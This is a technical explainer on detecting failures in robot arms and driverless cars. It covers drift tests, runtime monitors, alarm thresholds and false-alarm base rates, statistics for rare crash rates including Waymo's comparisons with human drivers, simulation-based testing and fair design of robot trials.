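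A faster design classifies a language model's internal representation of the scene without generating a written answer. It has the same weaknesses as distance scores, because a scene can have an unusual representation without requiring any action. Written answers are better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as a robot that has stopped making progress or a car that has already pulled over and must identify why the road is blocked.

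### Finding slow drift across a fleet

A change can be too small to show up in any one image. If a supplier alters a camera lens or a city replaces its street lamps, each image may still look normal even though the images on average differ from the training data. A company can detect this with a two-sample test, which compares two sets of images, such as a reference set from the training data and a sample from last week. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common statistic for this test.

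1. Run both sets of images through a network and keep the feature vectors. *Failing Loudly* (2018) applies MMD to learned representations in this way.
2. Compute the similarity of each pair of vectors with a kernel. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) uses k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones.
3. Compare similarity within the sets with similarity across them:

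   MMD² = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the new set) − 2 × (average k across the sets)

4. Pool the vectors, shuffle them into two random sets and recompute MMD², for example 999 times.
5. Count the shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value, the chance of a value this large if nothing has changed.

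Suppose each image has a single feature, with values 0 and 1 in the reference set and 2 and 3 in the new set. The similarity within each set is 0.61, and the average similarity between the sets is 0.22, so MMD² is 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.44, or about 0.77. The other two ways of dividing these four values into pairs give −0.64 and −0.12. The real division gives the largest value, but the p-value is still 1/3, the lowest possible with only three divisions. With a thousand images in each set, chance would rarely produce such a clear separation.

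*CADet* (2022) explains that shuffling works because the real division is just another random one if both sets come from the same distribution. Its value is then equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled values. For a fleet, the company should shuffle whole drives rather than single frames, because frames from the same drive aren't independent. The features also need scaling so that typical distances are around 1. If the distances are all around 50, every similarity is practically zero and the test can't detect anything.

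*Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) monitors for drift continuously by testing a sliding window of data. Repeated testing causes false alarms even if nothing changes, about 2.6 a year for a weekly test with a 5% significance level.

A low p-value also doesn't mean the model has become worse. With enough images, MMD will detect a slight colour change that has no effect on driving, so engineers still have to label some of the new images and measure the error. MMD is useful for detecting distribution shift but not individual long-tail events, because a single flooded road among 10,000 images hardly affects the averages.

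### Three monitors for robot arms

Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, checks whether a policy keeps to its plan. Many policies predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first few, then predict again, so successive predictions overlap. Sentinel samples a batch of possible sequences each time and uses a statistical distance, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), to measure how much the predictions for the overlapping time steps have changed. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right quickly builds up a high total.

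The consistency check can miss a policy that consistently puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also gives a vision-language model the video, the task description and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress. In tests consisting mostly of such failures, the consistency check alone detected 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model increased detection to 93% but also raised false alarms by 7 points.

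FAIL-Detect learns what normal operation looks like from successful runs alone. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested several failure scores in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* The most reliable one uses a network trained to turn the robot's observations into random noise with a known distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to become longer vectors than familiar ones, so the vector's squared length serves as the score. Computing it took about 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's consistency check with 256 sampled predictions.

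*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to detect failures from the internal features of a VLA model, using successful and failed runs. People only have to label each run as a success or a failure, not mark when it went wrong. The features of failing runs often look similar across tasks, so the network can be used on tasks it wasn't trained on. It adds less than a millisecond per decision.

| Monitor | What it needs | Detection and false alarms | When the alarm comes |
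|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Successful runs and a task description | Pushing a real chair: 10 of 10 failures detected, 1 false alarm in 10 successes | 9.6 seconds into the run on average |
| FAIL-Detect | Successful demonstrations and successful runs | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms | On average before a successful run would have ended |
| SAFE | Successful and failed runs on several tasks | AUC of 78 on new simulated tasks and 64 on new real ones | Often before a person would have stepped in |

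Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged as failures, so guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect's figures appear to use the best-performing failure score in each case, and a team choosing one score beforehand would probably do worse. AUC is the percentage chance that a failed run gets a higher failure score than a successful one, so guessing also gives 50%.

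On the real arm, SAFE performed much better on tasks in its training set (AUC 87) than on new ones (AUC 64). A simple nearest-neighbour score reached 60 on the new tasks. The figures varied by about 5 points between repetitions, so SAFE's lead there could be chance.

Lead time is hard to compare across these papers. Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. SAFE's evaluation is more informative because people watched the failed recordings and marked when they would have taken over. With one policy, the monitor flagged 40% of failures after the first time step, when the arm had barely moved, so it was probably responding to a difficult starting scene rather than to a mistake. The average detection time in *Progress Probes P²* (2026) includes only detected failures, so a monitor that misses the difficult ones can appear faster.

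Run length can also distort the scores. A successful run usually stops when the robot finishes, while a failed one continues to the time limit, so length alone could separate them perfectly. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that two monitors reached a perfect AUC when scored on whole runs, and attributes this to the difference in length. SAFE's developers avoided the problem in simulation by cutting all runs of a task to the same length.

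Sentinel's consistency score accumulates over a run, so it may partly measure elapsed time. In tests by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, it usually triggered an alarm only after an average successful run would have ended. But Agia and colleagues found that the score grows faster in failing runs, so it measures more than time.

Both methods did worse in another team's comparison. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that on a sorting task, Sentinel's consistency check detected 9% of failures, with false alarms in 14% of successful runs. FAIL-Detect's noise score detected 57%, with false alarms in 23%. The paper's own method detected 75%, with false alarms in 43%. Sentinel's check had detected 99% of failures in the box-closing task, so a team needs to test a monitor on its own robot before relying on a published rate.

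### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction uses successful runs to set the threshold above which a failure score triggers an alarm. Suppose a team records 19 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and uses the largest of those 19 values as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same distribution, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is 1/20, or 5%.

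In general, if the highest scores from n successful runs, one per run, are sorted in ascending order, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most α is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Agia and colleagues had ten successful runs for the real chair, so the lowest α this method can guarantee there is 1/11, or about 9%.

Normal scores may also change during a task, for example when the gripper closes. FAIL-Detect and SAFE therefore use a threshold that varies with time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes the same approach. Half of the successful runs give the average score μₜ at each time t and a scale sₜ for its normal variation. For each run in the other half, the team finds the largest rise above the average, measured in units of sₜ. If h is the value that a share 1 − α of these runs stay below, the threshold is

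μₜ + h sₜ

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it and miss every failure.

It also requires new successful runs to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A distribution shift breaks this condition. If a dark kitchen raises every score, the newest of the 20 runs will almost certainly rank highest, instead of being equally likely to hold any rank, and the monitor will raise an alarm even if the robot does the job. A shift could also lower the scores and hide real failures.

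Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of false alarm on real robot arms. They started a towel-folding task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and gave the robot a green towel in a cleaning task where the training towels were white or grey. With thresholds set from familiar conditions, some monitors flagged nearly all the successful runs. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a robot entering a new room doesn't have those runs yet. Some of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some alarms were reasonable.

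SAFE had the same difficulty with new tasks, where its false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the problem by adding distractor objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate SAFE. On a real arm, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.75 to 0.81 for one policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 for another. But 58% of the second policy's runs failed, so a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 on that policy. The published scores are averages over nine threshold settings, so a well-chosen setting might do better. Calibrating on altered scenes also helps only with changes the team thought to include.

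### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a car meets one dangerous second in 10,000 seconds of driving, or just under three hours. Its monitor detects 95% of dangerous seconds and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. The expected numbers are

true alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The car therefore raises about 100 false alarms for each true one, with a false alarm every 100 seconds. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for false and true alarms to be equally common.

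Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If errors in successive seconds were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01%, and the monitor would still detect about 90% of dangers lasting two seconds. But low sun that causes a false alarm in one second will probably still be there in the next, so the real improvement would be smaller. A car moving at 50 km/h would also travel another 14 metres during the extra second.

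False-alarm rates for robot arms can look better partly because papers usually report them per run. If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm each second and the errors were independent, it would interrupt 45% of successful one-minute runs.

The ratio of true to false alarms also gets worse as the policy improves. If a policy fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, a monitor with 95% detection and 5% false alarms per run raises 19 true alarms and 49 false ones. If a better policy fails only twice, the same monitor raises about 2 true alarms and 50 false ones. The people responding to the alarms then have good reason to ignore them.

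### What a robot arm can do after an alarm

A false alarm matters little if the robot only pauses for a moment, and much more if a person has to clear the table and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if it stops and resets after each one. In simplified notation, the break-even rate per successful run is

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × (d × S / W)

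Here p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor detects, S is the average time saved by ending a failed run early, and W is the time lost to a false alarm, including the reset and the repeated attempt. Suppose 10% of runs fail and the monitor detects all of them. If stopping early saves 0.2 of the time a reset takes and a false alarm wastes 1.1 times the time a reset takes, the monitor saves time overall only if it raises false alarms in fewer than about 2% of successful runs. If only 2% of runs fail, that limit drops to about 0.4%.

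In their simulated tasks, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a monitor that detected every failure immediately was worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. A real monitor set for a 5% rate used more resources per completed task, on average, than having no monitor. However, the study counted only time and resets as resources, and all its failures were runs that reached the time limit. In one example, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would rise from 2% to 12% if stopping a failure also prevented damage equivalent to one reset.

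Resetting isn't always necessary. The researchers restored failed runs to many earlier points and let the policy either continue or first perform a scripted recovery, in which it paused, released any object it held and drew back. Of 66 failed runs by OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 14 had a point from which continuing was likely to succeed at least half the time. With the recovery as a second option, the number rose to 34. The other 32 had no such point, so an earlier alarm could have saved time but probably wouldn't have prevented the failure. In some other conditions, the scripted recovery made success less likely.

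Identifying the type of failure could help a robot choose a better recovery. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a monitor for this on a real robot with five types of failure, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The monitor identified the correct type in 54% to 57% of cases on familiar tasks but only 13% to 22% on new tasks, where it would be almost no help in choosing a recovery.

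### When a car should slow down, stop or ask for help

Slowing down is the mildest fallback for a car, and the easiest to justify when most alarms are false. It is particularly useful when the car can't see far. To stop within the distance it can see, a car needs

distance ≥ v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. With 40 metres of visibility in fog, a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car can travel at about 50 km/h. Slowing down doesn't make every danger safer, though, as the flooded road in San Antonio showed.

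A car can also request help from a remote person by sending camera images and a question, such as whether it may drive around a stopped lorry. The person answers or suggests a path, while the car's own software continues to steer and brake. This works only if the car can wait safely, which usually means slowing down or stopping. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 139 metres in that time.

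Remote help also depends on few false alarms. If 1,000 cars each raise a false alarm every 100 seconds, and each alarm takes 20 seconds to answer, the company needs 200 people answering without a break. A power cut can multiply the requests, as it did in San Francisco. A person can also give the wrong answer, as a remote worker reportedly did when a Waymo car was waiting behind a school bus.

Stopping removes the danger of driving into something ahead, but the car can then be hit from behind. Suppose a car stops in a freeway lane just past a bend, where following drivers can first see it from 100 metres away. A driver at 110 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 46 metres before braking and about another 67 metres while braking, for a total of 113 metres. The driver therefore hits the stopped car unless there is room to steer around it. Stopping on a railway crossing or in front of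 a fire station can be even worse.

The car therefore needs to look for a safe place to stop before it has to stop. A wide shoulder 300 metres ahead may be a better choice than the current lane if the car can still detect the road well enough to reach it. If its cameras can no longer detect the road, it may have to stop where it is and turn on its hazard lights. Pulling over can also be the wrong choice, as it was in the Cruise accident.

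Robot arms have similar problems on a smaller scale. An arm that stops while carrying an empty box across a table usually does no harm, but one that stops while pouring boiling water will keep pouring. It needs to turn the kettle upright first, even though the monitor has just indicated that its next movement may be unreliable. Engineers can reduce that risk by using a simple, separately tested movement instead of the policy that triggered the alarm.

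## Measuring how often rare failures occur

A fleet that has driven a million miles without a fatal crash may be very safe or just lucky. Counting events can eventually show which, but when the events are rare, this takes a great many miles.

### The rule of three

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

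e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes were higher than 3/n per mile, it would have more than a 95% chance of at least one fatal crash in n miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million miles without a fatal crash therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3 per million miles, which is about 270 times the US rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

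In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The best-known figure, 275 million miles, also appears in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). It is 3 divided by the death rate for human drivers, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

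The required distance increases as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, a rate that requires 273 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99, which requires 303 million miles.

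These distances also assume no fatal crashes. After one, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the fleet needs about 430 million miles to bring that bound down to the 2025 rate. If a fleet's true rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, it needs about 5 billion miles before the expected difference exceeds the margin of error.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of 2016 would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive such distances, so test driving alone couldn't prove the cars safe before release. Fleets are now far larger, and Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Based on the earlier total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), it added about 92 million miles in six months in its four longest-served areas. But Waymo drove most of its miles after the public had started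 riding in the cars.

Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes alone, and Philip Koopman makes the same point in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. The national death rate is also not directly comparable with Waymo's because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets.

The same reasoning applies to robot trials. If a robot succeeds with probability p, the chance of 20 successes in 20 trials is p²⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.86, so a perfect score shows only that the success rate is probably above 86%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 99% takes 299 successes in a row. The range of plausible rates is wider after an imperfect score. The arm that folded a towel in 14 of 20 trials could have a true success rate from about 46% to 88%.

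### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Injuries are common enough for a useful comparison. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Waymo combines its reports with its mileage. Its latest rates per million miles, through June 2026, are:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95 |
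| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95 |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police reports and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Two human drivers who hit each other produce one crash but two crashed vehicles, so comparing the fleet's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous.

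People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for reported injuries, assuming that 32% are missing. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment accounts for about 39% of the gap between the two rates. Waymo doesn't adjust the airbag and serious-injury rates, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

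The human-driver benchmark doesn't account for time of day, because its traffic estimates are annual averages. It also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right comparison for judging whether replacing today's driving would reduce injuries. Careful, sober drivers would be a stricter benchmark.

### Independent checks and criticisms

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers read the narratives that companies had filed for crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

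Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so the true rates would be equal only if the coders who classified the crashes had mistakenly dismissed about 136 reportable ones. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often.

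IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The studies cover different years and outcomes, but part of the difference probably comes from the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used human rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where it drives.

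Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap. However, Waymo helped with this study, and even the IIHS study relied on Waymo's mileage data.

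Company narratives can also leave out evidence. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test of police reportability to reports from all companies. In 512 crashes, another field in the report named a police agency, but the model classified 237 of them as not reportable because the narrative didn't mention the police. Studies that rely on narratives may therefore miss some reportable crashes. Airbag deployment is a more reliable measure because companies record it in a separate field, and Teoh and colleagues counted every crash in which an airbag deployed.

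Many driverless cars are empty, so there is nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above a minimum severity injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. But these are percentages of crashes, so they don't measure how often crashes happen. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes fell by about as much as its injury crashes. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

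There is less evidence on the most serious crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Impact NYC reports a significantly higher rate of such crashes for Waymo than for New York's for-hire cars, although it found fewer injury crashes overall. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller quotes this finding but rejects it. The two comparisons use different benchmarks, all drivers and for-hire drivers, and with so few serious crashes, a handful of crashes or a different definition of "serious" could change the ratio a lot.

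### How an average hides a repeated failure

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies greatly by crash type. At human rates, its cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. But the 11 crash types in Waymo's statistics are broad, and none is specific to encounters with a stopped school bus or an officer directing traffic.

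If a situation occurs once every 100,000 miles, a fleet that drives 271 million miles encounters it about 2,700 times. If the fleet handles it wrongly one time in 10, it fails about 270 times, whereas human drivers who handle it wrongly one time in 1,000 would fail about three times. If 1% of failures injure someone, the fleet has about three more injury crashes than human drivers would. Those three would be hard to detect in Waymo's total of about 180, because chance alone typically changes a count of that size by 13.

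The fleet would then be 100 times worse than human drivers in this situation and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Passengers might reasonably care most about the overall crash rate, but a road worker who stands in closed lanes every night is at risk in the very situation where the fleet does worse. Waymo's public comparison covers only surface streets, so it can't show how its cars handle closed freeway lanes.

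Dividing the number of failures in a rare situation by the number of times the cars encountered it gives a better measure than counting failures alone. Crash reports alone don't include the number of encounters, because a car that stops correctly for a school bus produces no report. The company has to search its driving logs for successes as well as failures.

### Software updates and old miles

Pooling all of a fleet's miles treats them as if the same software had driven them all. Waymo pools miles from different software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group, and it notes that recent releases account for a growing share of the miles. Pooled data are reasonable for estimating how many injuries the fleet has avoided so far, but they are weaker evidence about the newest release.

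Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles without a certain failure, then another 20 million on a new release, still without it. Pooling the miles gives an upper bound of 3/270 million, or 1.1 failures per 100 million miles. Using only the new release's miles gives 15 per 100 million. The pooled bound is sensible if the update changed only the map colours on the passenger's screen, but the higher one may better reflect what the company knows if the update changed how the car predicts other vehicles.

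An engineer could compromise by counting each old mile as a fifth of a new one. The fleet would then have the equivalent of 70 million miles and an upper bound of 4.3 per 100 million miles. But the discount is a judgement about how similar the releases are, and the right value can't be calculated from the mileage. As the school-bus defect showed, a change in one part of the software can break a rule elsewhere that engineers hadn't changed.

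Pooling data from several releases can also hide a bad one, even after its failures have been recorded. If one release drives a tenth of the miles and fails ten times as often per mile as the others, the pooled failure rate is only 1.9 times theirs.

### Conditions, catalogues and near misses

Splitting results by condition shows where a fleet is weak, but each group contains fewer events. Waymo reports no serious crashes in the Atlanta area, which it lists as a 100% reduction. At the human benchmark rate, the 8.6 million miles its cars had driven there would produce an average of 1.9 serious crashes. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Waymo's serious-crash rate there is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where the benchmark rate would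 produce about ten, so chance is a very unlikely explanation there.

For conditions that hardly ever occur, engineers can build a catalogue of scenarios and test each one on a track or in simulation. If scenario i occurs fᵢ times per mile and the car fails in a share qᵢ of the tests, the overall failure rate is

R = Σ fᵢ qᵢ

Researchers can estimate a car's overall failure rate from a catalogue of scenarios by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by how often the car fails in it, then adding the results. The first number requires road data, and the second requires tests. A car that passes 299 of 299 varied tests with flooded roads probably fails in fewer than 1% of such cases, provided the tests vary in the ways real floods do. Repeating one simulated flood 299 times gives almost no evidence of how the car would handle a different flood. The total also excludes failures in any scenario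 missing from the catalogue.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they provide more data. A common measure is time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 10 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. If a fleet has 100 events with a time to collision below some limit, the count has a margin of error of about 20%, which is precise enough to detect a large change after an update.

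A drop in near misses doesn't always mean a drop in crashes. Software that brakes late but reliably may produce many near misses and few crashes, while software that fails to detect a pedestrian may have no near misses before it hits one. Time to collision, a measure used to identify near misses, also doesn't fit some dangers. Xu and colleagues point out that it is hard to define for a flock of birds, and a car in an empty closed lane isn't approaching anything.

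### Importance sampling

Simulation can test rare events without waiting for them. Ordinary random simulation wastes most of its runs on easy driving, so importance sampling deliberately makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulator. If F(x) is 1 when the car fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N runs is

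failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The ratio is the same kind of weight that engineers use to correct a training set, except that here they choose q themselves.

If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at 1 in 10,000 crossings, and the car fails in 2% of those cases, the failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.02, or 2 per million crossings. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million runs to produce about ten failures.

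With importance sampling, the engineers put a hidden pedestrian in half of 1,000 runs. About 500 runs contain one and about ten fail. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

(10 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 2 per million

Both methods have a margin of error of roughly 60% because each estimate is based on ten failures, but importance sampling needs only one run for every 5,000 the other method needs.

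The estimate depends directly on how often hidden pedestrians are assumed to appear. If they really appear at 1 in 2,000 crossings, the true failure rate is 10 per million, five times the estimate. Running the simulator a million more times would reduce the random error but wouldn't reveal this mistake. More runs wouldn't reveal errors from unrealistic pedestrians either. If simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones, and the car's real failure rate with hidden pedestrians is 6%, the estimate is a third of the true rate.

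The 1,000 runs also don't show that ordinary crossings are safe. About 500 of them had no hidden pedestrian, and if none of those failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. That is 3,000 times the estimate for hidden pedestrians. Importance sampling measures the dangers that engineers already suspect but provides little information about others.

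A badly chosen q can make the estimate less reliable than one from ordinary simulation. If a failure occurs in situations that the simulator generates 100 times less often than they occur on the road, the engineers will usually see no such failures and underestimate the failure rate. When one does appear, its weight of 100 can dominate the estimate.

### Stress testing with an adaptive search

If engineers don't know which situations to make more common in a simulation, they can have an algorithm search for them. In adaptive stress testing, the algorithm controls disturbances such as a pedestrian's steps and sensor errors. It receives a reward when the car fails and a penalty for improbable disturbances, so over many runs it learns to cause failures with the most probable disturbances it can find.

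The penalty is usually based on log-probability. If a sensor's errors follow a normal distribution, an error of z standard deviations lowers the log-probability by z²/2 compared with no error. One error of five standard deviations lowers it by 12.5, while three errors of two standard deviations lower it by 2 each, or 6 in total. If both sequences make the car hit a pedestrian, the algorithm gives the second a higher score because it is about e^6.5, or 665, times as likely.

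Searching for a likely path to a crash gives engineers a specific failure to examine, but it doesn't give them a failure rate, because it doesn't add up the probabilities of all such paths. Engineers can use the failures it finds to choose the sampling distribution q for importance sampling. Some of these failures may depend on faults in the simulator, such as a pedestrian who turns faster than a person can. A search that finds no crash is weak evidence of safety, since a different algorithm or more computing time might have found one.

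### Waymo's long-tail dataset

Recordings of rare scenes avoid unrealistic images, but the policy can't change what happens in them. Xu and colleagues' dataset, WOD-E2E, contains 4,021 segments from Waymo's driving logs, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Each segment includes views from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a simple route command such as "go left".

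The search used labels that Waymo's software automatically attaches to its logs. Its criteria included a cyclist losing control, a uniformed person directing traffic and an open car door on a narrow road. The rules could miss objects that the software never detected, although a language model also searched for unusual objects.

Many driving benchmarks score a planned path by its average distance from the path the recorded car took. This can reward a collision. For example, the recorded car might have passed 2 metres to the right of a mattress in the lane, when passing 2 metres to the left would have been just as safe. At the mattress, the left-hand path is 4 metres from the recorded one, while a path straight into the mattress is only 2 metres from it, so the path that hits the mattress scores better.

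Xu and colleagues replaced the recording with human ratings. Reviewers chose the moment when the car first had to respond, and a model proposed up to 64 paths. Reviewers then picked three from a varied sample of these paths and rated each out of 10. They normally took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one path in every scene had to score 6 or more, the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

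A model's path earns the full rating of a human-rated path if it stays close enough to it. Otherwise, the score for that path is

s × 0.1^(m − 1)

Here s is the human rating, and m is the larger of the sideways and lengthways ratios of the model's distance from the rated path to the allowed distance. At normal speeds the allowed sideways distance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The limits are tighter at low speed. The final score is the average of the best matches at three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4.

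For example, a model follows a path rated 10. After three seconds it is within both limits and scores 10. After five seconds it is 2.7 metres to one side of the path, so m is 1.5 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If no other rated path is a better match, the final score is the average of the two scores, 6.6.

Poutine scored 7.986 in the 2025 challenge, the highest of the models with a detailed report. HMVLM and AutoVLA, which were built on the same language model, scored 7.736 and 7.556. Swin-Trajectory, a much smaller network, scored 7.543, so the large models' advantage was modest.

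Poutine's final training rewarded it for the human-based score itself, while AutoVLA's rewarded it for staying close to the recorded path. This may explain some of the difference, though their training data also differed. Because of that reward, Poutine's score partly measures how well it learned to satisfy this particular test.

Because the minimum score is 4, rare severe failures barely lower a model's average. A model that turns right when every rated path turns left still gets a 4. A model that scores 8.2 in 95% of scenes and 4 in the other 5% averages 7.99, about the same as one that scores 8.0 every time. A company choosing between them would need to know the number of very low scores as well as the average. The test is also open-loop, so neither model has to recover from its own mistakes.

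### Fair trials for robot arms

Robot trials have fewer hidden variables than driving on public roads, but people can bias them. An operator who knows which policy is new may place a cup in a slightly easier position or wait longer before declaring a failure. In a blinded trial, a computer selects which policy runs, and the operator can't see which one it is. The team also has to define success beforehand, since "the towel is folded" can mean several things.

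Testing two policies in random order helps keep changes in test conditions from biasing the comparison. If a team tests one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a difference in their failure rates could come from sunlight, a worn gripper or a slightly moved camera. Starting both policies from the same arrangement of objects also reduces chance variation, as in the paired kitchen simulations of RoboCasa-Shift.

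Even a fair comparison of two policies needs more trials than robot papers often report. Suppose one policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and another in 17. The second policy's success rate is 15 percentage points higher, but the margin of error on that difference is about 25 points either way. If the true success rates are 70% and 85%, a team needs about 120 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

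Teams are tempted to check the results as they go and stop once the new policy looks better. With an ordinary 5% test, checking five times raises the chance of a false claim to about 14%, and checking ten times to about 19%. A sequential test allows repeated checks without this increase.

A simple version uses pairs of trials from the same starting arrangement and ignores the pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail. Start with a score of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 each time only the new policy succeeds and by 0.5 each time only the old one does. If the policies are equally good, each outcome has a probability of one half, so the expected multiplier is

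0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can check the score after every pair and stop when it reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins.

Large improvements take few trials to confirm, but small ones can take hundreds. The result applies only to the arrangements tested, so a policy that clearly outperforms another with ordinary cups can still drop every transparent one.

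### Learned video simulators as evaluators

Real robot trials are slow because somebody has to reset the table each time. A learned video simulator avoids this by predicting the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. The policy chooses its next action from the predicted images, which makes the test closed-loop, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model judges whether the task succeeded. Engineers can alter the first image to add an unfamiliar object or a different tabletop.

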